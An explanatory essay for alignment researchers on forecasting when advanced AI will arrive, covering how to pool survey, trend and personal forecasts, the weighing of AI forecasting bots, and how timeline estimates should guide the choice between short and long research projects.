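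Insiders' measurements deserve more trust than their impressions. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and how much faster staff work is different from how fast the models improve. If AI made people 12 times faster at half the work and no faster at the rest, they would finish all of it only 1.8 times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

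An alignment researcher who knows people at AI companies should ask them about results before asking when they expect particular capabilities. She could ask how long it takes to turn an idea into a finished experiment, compared with a year ago, and which steps are still delayed by a lack of people or chips. Employees may not be free to answer, but their answers would be less easily biased by hope than a guess about 2030, and she could use them in her own model.

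Anthropic has proposed publishing some of this information regularly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to measure how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check the figures. With several teams examining the data, agreement between them would start to count as evidence, especially if other companies gave them access too.

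## How should a researcher combine mainstream opinion with their own model?

An alignment researcher usually has to choose a project before companies publish better measurements, so she has to work with conflicting forecasts. Suppose she wants to know the probability that, by the end of 2030, AI agents will be able to complete a whole machine-learning research project without human help. The mainstream estimate is 10%, the estimate from extending the trend in the length of tasks AI agents can complete is 40%, and the estimate from her own model is 60%. These figures are invented, but forecasters often differ this much.

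She can combine them in six steps.

1. Write down her independent impression, 60%, before looking up anyone else's number. She may think a colleague's technical argument convinced her when she really just adopted the colleague's date. If she can't name an observation that would lower her 60%, she probably borrowed it.
2. Collect outside estimates of the same event. A survey answer about HLMI isn't an estimate for research agents, so she has to adjust for the difference in definition first.
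3. Ask where each estimate came from, and give less weight to those that share a source. If her own model starts from METR's task lengths, it overlaps with the trend extrapolation.
4. Weight each estimate by how well its source has done on similar questions. ESPAI respondents' recent forecasts for language and mathematics were much too late, so she might give mainstream opinion a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. Her own model deserves 0.4 only if she has scored some of its earlier predictions.
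5. Pool the estimates into one probability.
6. Work out what would change the result, and whether that would change what she does.

The second step is harder than it looks because a survey's headline figure depends on how someone pooled the answers. AI Impacts averaged the 2023 answers about HLMI and got a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031. Adamczewski prefers a combined curve based on medians, which gives a 20% chance only by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073, but has very little confidence that medians are better than averages here.

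### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest way to pool forecasts is to average the probabilities. If source *i* gives probability *p*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃.

With equal weights, the three forecasts give (10 + 40 + 60)/3, or about 37%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10%, 40% and 60% become 1/9, 2/3 and 3/2. To pool them, she raises each to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

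(1/9)^(1/3) × (2/3)^(1/3) × (3/2)^(1/3) = (1/9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.48.

Odds of 0.48 correspond to a probability of 0.48/1.48, or about 32%. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging the probabilities gives 42% and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 39%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay, argues for the first method. If the researcher thinks one of her three sources is roughly right but has no idea which, then by the ordinary rules of probability she should average their figures, since each has a one-in-three chance of being the correct one.

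The essay also points out that geometric means of odds may not add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the arrival of a milestone among three periods: before 2030, the 2030s, and later or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. Every period then has one forecast of 50% and two of 25%, so each should get a third. But the geometric mean of the odds gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The researcher could scale all three up to reach 100%, but then her probability for "before 2030" would depend on whether she had also asked about the other periods.

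The reason to use odds is that very low and very high probabilities can contain a lot of information. Someone who says "one in a thousand" is claiming to know much more than someone who says "one in ten", but the difference barely changes an average of probabilities. If the mainstream forecast were 0.1% instead of 10%, the equally weighted average would fall only from 37% to 33%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, would fall from 32% to 9%.

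Whether to believe an outlying estimate depends on who is making it. One reader of the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make lottery tickets a very good investment. But another reader described a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person had looked up the answer, so the numbers alone can't show which case we are in.

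The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the researcher pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose all three of her sources agree that a piece of news is three times as likely if the milestone will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. Tripling the pooled odds of 0.48 gives 59%, and so does tripling each source's odds and then pooling. If she averages probabilities instead, she gets 63% by pooling first and 58% by updating first.

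Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), argue that this may not be a fault. They imagine two equally expert people, one who thinks a horse probably won yesterday's race and one who thinks it probably lost. When both read that it won, the first has made the better prediction and deserves more weight. A theorem by Howard Raiffa gives the new weights. Each person's old weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the news, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the researcher's case, equal weights become 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. If she uses these to average the updated forecasts, she gets 63% again, which removes the inconsistency.

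On forecasting sites, averaging the odds has been slightly more accurate than averaging the probabilities. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of the odds had a Brier score of about 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the average of probabilities, when both methods gave recent forecasts more weight. Most of these questions were about near-term events, and the forecasters had plenty of practice.

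The geometric mean of odds fails on ESPAI, a survey of ML researchers, because many respondents' fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero makes the pooled odds zero. Adamczewski tried limiting extreme answers and found that the plain average roughly matched a geometric mean that treated everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. Those limits discard much of what respondents said, but a researcher has reason to distrust the extreme answers, since respondents in 2022 gave less than a 10% chance to several milestones that arrived within months.

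Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single method works for every purpose. A researcher combining a survey with her own model to choose a project should probably average the probabilities, because a project's expected value is proportional to its probability of success. If she were pooling a few forecasters with good records at low probabilities, the geometric mean would be better.

### How much the weights matter

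For these three forecasts, the choice of weights matters more than the choice of method.

| Mainstream | Trend | Own model | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 26% | 21% |
| 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 33% | 28% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 37% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 42% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 46% | 43% |

Changing the weights moves the answer by about 20 percentage points, compared with three to five for switching methods. Weights also mattered more in the Metaculus data, where giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score of the geometric mean from 0.130 to about 0.116, more than twice the gain from switching methods. This is a reason to give less weight to survey answers from 2023, regardless of who gave them.

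The second row allows for shared sources. If the errors in the trend extrapolation and in her own model have a correlation of 0.5, the two together count as only 1.33 independent forecasts. Giving them that combined weight, against 1 for the mainstream, lowers the average to 33%. Her opinion of ML researchers' record raises the estimate and the overlap between her other two sources lowers it. She can't measure either effect very precisely, so she would do better to report "about 30% to 45%" than 42%.

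Raiffa's rule lets a researcher decide in advance how future results will change the weight she gives each source. Suppose she wants the probability that an agent will write an ML paper that conference reviewers would accept by the end of 2027, and gets 20% from ML researchers, 60% from the trend and 70% from her own model. If an agent does, weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 should become 0.07, 0.43 and 0.50. If none does, they should become 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27. Writing down these updates now makes it harder for her to explain away a failed forecast later. One result can still reflect luck, particularly if the reviewers are lenient, so she should choose several questions that don't all depend on the same advance.

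### Pushing a pooled forecast towards the extremes

Some forecasters extremise the pooled probability, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. They usually raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the researcher's equally weighted odds of 0.48 become 0.33, and her probability falls from 32% to 25%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. First, a forecaster who is nearly certain has room for a large error only towards the middle of the scale, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Using medians avoids this problem. Second, each forecaster is cautious because they know they have only part of the evidence, but the group has much more of it between them. This applies to medians too.

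*Average probabilities, not log odds* has an example that shows both why the second reason is sound and why it is hard to apply. Two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each end up at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one, so their combined evidence favours it by nine to one, and someone who knows this should say 10%. If both experts had instead started at 10% and moved up to 25%, they would report the same figures, but their combined evidence would favour "yes" by nine to one and the right answer would be 50%.

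Raising the odds to a power assumes that everyone started at 50%, and it lowers the researcher's pooled forecast from 32% to 25%. If her sources had instead started from a base rate of 10%, the same degree of extremising would raise the forecast to 50%. For a milestone without precedent, nobody can be very confident about where the forecasters started.

Extremising is therefore justified when the forecasters have different evidence, their starting point is reasonably clear, and earlier pooled forecasts from the same group have proved too cautious. A team of geopolitical forecasters may meet all three conditions. ML researchers, trend extrapolators and the researcher herself have mostly read the same papers and benchmark results, so she should not extremise her pooled forecast.

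### AI systems as another source

Since 2026 the researcher can also ask an AI forecasting system, which typically uses a language model to search for evidence, consider several arguments and produce a probability. In July, for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked one whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

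Metaculus has run the most useful comparisons of forecasting bots with people. In the summer 2026 round, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, so a gap of 0.26 means their probabilities differed by about a quarter of one percent. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to the bots giving 57% to an outcome that the professionals gave 70%.

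Individual professionals still had an edge in the summer round, with four of the ten beating every individual bot. Other tests also point to near-equality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark, although the Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for the change in questions. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't match the best human forecasters.

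All these results come from questions whose answers were known soon afterwards. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the previous round, in which both teams answered 99 questions about events due within months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Forecasters can learn from past quarters, and each season gives the bots' developers new scores to improve on. No developer has been able to test a system's forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Alexander warns that we have much less evidence about how these systems handle long-term changes to society and truly strange events.

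Alexander also shows how tempting it is to use that warning selectively. Alexander's own movement was spending heavily to bring about a US–China treaty to slow AI, verified through data centres, and two systems put the chance of such a treaty at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside the systems' range, and admitted that this looked bad.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds the objection that the top AI systems may mostly be repeating market prices instead of making their own forecasts. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable and also applies to AI timelines. A system that searches the web for "when will AGI arrive" will find ESPAI, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, and its answer may do little more than summarize forecasts the researcher has already included. If she pools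 that answer as a fourth source with equal weight, she would then be counting those forecasts twice.

A researcher can get more out of an AI forecaster by asking it questions that will resolve within a year about steps toward human-level AI, such as what the next benchmark scores will be or whether a company will expand its computing power on schedule. At $8 a question, she can afford to ask fifty, wording each in two ways to check whether the answers agree. For the date of human-level AI, the forecaster's list of considerations may be useful even if its probability isn't.

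### The case for working on short timelines

The researcher can't decide what to work on from a probability of 42% alone. Many alignment researchers think they should act as if advanced AI will arrive early, even if they believe it will probably arrive later.

One argument is that work matters more if it prepares for advanced AI to arrive early. If it arrives within five years, only people already in the field will have had time to prepare, so each of them makes a larger difference than if it arrives in twenty, when thousands more may have joined. Researchers can also better predict what near-term systems will look like, since the leading companies and training methods will probably resemble today's. Early arrival may also be more dangerous, because developers will have had less time to learn how to control their systems. Finally, a tool built for 2028 may still be useful in 2035, but a theory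 finished in 2041 would be too late if advanced AI arrived in 2028.

There are good replies to most of these arguments. A person who founds a research field or trains students can have many times the effect of someone working alone, but only after a decade or so. Tools built for today's agents may be useless for whatever replaces them. Early work also stops being neglected if everyone accepts the argument for it. Its leverage depends on how many people are already doing it, and people who know the field well disagree about whether the field has shifted too far toward early work.

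*Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 forum post, argues that if every new model makes you change your strategy, you should avoid the problem by looking for work that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives. That is good advice for someone deciding whether to improve a laboratory's security, which is worth doing on any timeline. But some valuable projects take fifteen years, and a researcher can't judge them without some idea of how likely she is to finish in time.

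### Why a field needs people who back the less likely view

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that a scientific community can do better if some members pursue a theory that most or even all of them think is probably wrong. If every chemist in the 1780s had worked only on the theory with the most support at the time, nobody would have been ready for it to fail.

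A simple model shows how this applies to timelines. Suppose a field has 20 researchers, who all agree that advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving early and a 40% chance of arriving late. Each scenario needs its own solution, and each researcher who works on one has an independent 10% chance of finding it. If *n* researchers work on the early scenario, the chance that at least one of them finds its solution is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

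If all 20 prepare for the more likely scenario, the field's chance of having the solution it needs is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 53%. If 12 prepare for an early arrival and eight for a late one, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 66%.

This is the best possible split. Eight of the 20 should spend their careers on a scenario they consider less likely, and they can do so without changing their forecasts.

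Kitcher also argued that ambition can produce a sensible division of labour without anyone planning it. In his model, if successful researchers share the credit equally and each person joins the group that offers the best chance of credit, 15 people end up working on the early scenario and five on the late one. This split gives the field a 64% chance of success, almost as good as the best split.

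The model is simplified, since work on one scenario often helps with the other and nobody knows the exact numbers. But it shows why a newcomer should find out how many people already work on each scenario. If 15 people are preparing for an early arrival and five for a late one, an additional researcher raises the field's chance by 1.2 percentage points in the first group and 2.4 in the second. She would do about twice as much good by working on the late scenario, even though she thinks the early one is more likely. With ten people in each group, the early scenario would be the better choice.

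### The tool and the theory again

The researcher can use a pooled forecast to compare her two-year tool with the fifteen-year theory. As before, a project is worth nothing if advanced AI arrives before it is finished, and a theory finished in time is worth three times as much as a tool finished in time. The figures for the trend extrapolation are again invented.

| Source | Weight | AI within 2 years | AI within 15 years | Value of tool | Value of theory |
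|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Trend | 0.4 | 15% | 65% | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Own model | 0.4 | 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Pooled | | 16% | 66% | 0.84 | 1.02 |

The theory scores higher than the tool, although her own model favours the tool. Because she averaged probabilities, each project's pooled value is also the weighted average of its values under the three forecasts. In the table, the mainstream forecast contributes 0.36 of the theory's 1.02 despite its small weight. ML researchers' dates may still influence the decision of someone who gives them little credence, because long projects are valuable mainly if those dates are right.

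The tool could still be the better choice if it would matter more when AI arrives early. There is a 50% chance that AI arrives after the tool is finished but within fifteen years. Suppose the tool is worth *L* in that case, because few other people will have had time to prepare, and 1 if AI arrives later. Its expected value is then 0.5*L* + 0.34, which exceeds the theory's 1.02 once *L* is above 1.36. If she expects the tool to be obsolete and worth nothing after fifteen years, *L* has to be above 2.04. So she needs to ask whether her work would matter a third more or twice as much if AI arrives early, and whether today's agents will resemble those of 2041. Another month of refining her timeline probably wouldn't answer either question.

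The order of the projects also matters if she can expect funding for both. Suppose the pooled chance of AI within 17 years is 70%. Building the tool first and then developing the theory is worth 0.84 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.74, while starting with the theory is worth 1.02 + 0.30 = 1.32. Building the tool first is better because delaying the theory by two years removes a fairly small part of its expected value, whereas the tool would lose most of its value if it had to wait fifteen years. She would also know much more about AI progress when she had to commit to the theory at the end of 2028. However, building the tool first fails if the funding or the students for the theory are available only now.

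### Is it worth having a model of one's own?

A researcher who plans to pool her forecast with other people's might wonder why she should make one at all. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong essay from March 2026, describes a case of complete deference. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Cotra had spent thousands more hours on the question and had better information, so the writer half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

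The essay rejects this, though it doesn't claim that its author can beat Kokotajlo. It argues that people who defer blindly can't respond to new evidence themselves, and that surveys and prediction markets become less informative as more participants copy each other. It recommends "mindful" deference, which means learning why the experts believe what they do before relying on them. It also warns that thinking about whom to trust can be a way to avoid the subject, even when it feels rigorous and humble.

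The essay's most practical argument for an alignment researcher is that understanding the reasons behind a forecast helps with her work. She can't tell from a date of 2032 whether to expect one system that learns on the job or thousands of narrow agents checking each other's code. A model of how AI will improve, even one that predicts the date poorly, gives her some idea of what her tool will have to monitor.

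The obvious objection is that most people's models are bad, and that adding bad forecasts to good ones makes the result worse. In the summer round, the ten best Metaculus bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08, according to Wilson. In the spring, teams stopped improving at about ten members and then got worse. Bots are an imperfect stand-in for people because many use the same few language models, but alignment researchers who have all read the same scenario may resemble them in this respect.

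Whether a noisy model helps depends on how much weight it gets and how independent it is. Suppose the mainstream date for some milestone is typically off by 10 years and the researcher's own date by 20, with unrelated errors. If she gives her own date a weight of *w*, the typical error of the combination is

√(400*w*² + 100(1 − *w*)²).

If she gives her own model a weight of 0.2, the error falls from 10 years to 8.9, so the model improves the forecast even though it is half as accurate as mainstream opinion. At a weight of 0.5, the error rises to 11.2 years, and she would do better to ignore her model. The break-even weight is 0.4.

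That assumes her errors are uncorrelated with the mainstream's. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight for her model is exactly zero. A rough model built from evidence that few others have looked at can therefore be worth more to the group than a careful one built from the papers everyone reads. Most people's models do add noise to a forecast that counts everyone equally, but that isn't a reason to stop building them, because a researcher can learn a great deal from her model even if she gives it a weight of 0.1.

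### Reporting both figures

The researcher now has two estimates, her own and one that combines it with mainstream opinion. If she doesn't say which one she is reporting, other people may count the survey twice. Suppose five colleagues each estimate 60%, average that with a survey's 10%, and report 35%. A team leader who averages the 35% with the same survey gets 22.5%.

For this reason, some forecasters publicly state a figure close to their independent impression and say that they are doing so. This helps other forecasters, but a funder or new student who wants to know what to plan for may mistake the number for the forecaster's best guess. With one more sentence, the researcher could give both figures: "My own model gives 60%. After including ESPAI and the trend in task lengths, I'd say 42%, and I'd act on the second figure."

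*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends naming the source of any borrowed view, so that anyone who doubts it can question the person who holds it. It also suggests saying what would make you stop deferring. For example, the researcher might say that she will halve the weight she gives ESPAI if agents write publishable ML papers by the end of 2027. A colleague who disagrees can then argue about that test rather than about whether ML researchers are sensible.

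Forecasts of dates also need more than one number. A forecaster who says "2031" may mean that there is an even chance by then, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2060. Most listeners will hear a prediction for around 2031 and will think in 2033 that it has failed. Giving the years for 10%, 50% and 90% avoids this and helps someone with a fifteen-year project estimate the probability she needs. Even for a general audience, "it could happen before 2030, and it will probably happen before 2045" is more informative than a single year and hardly longer.
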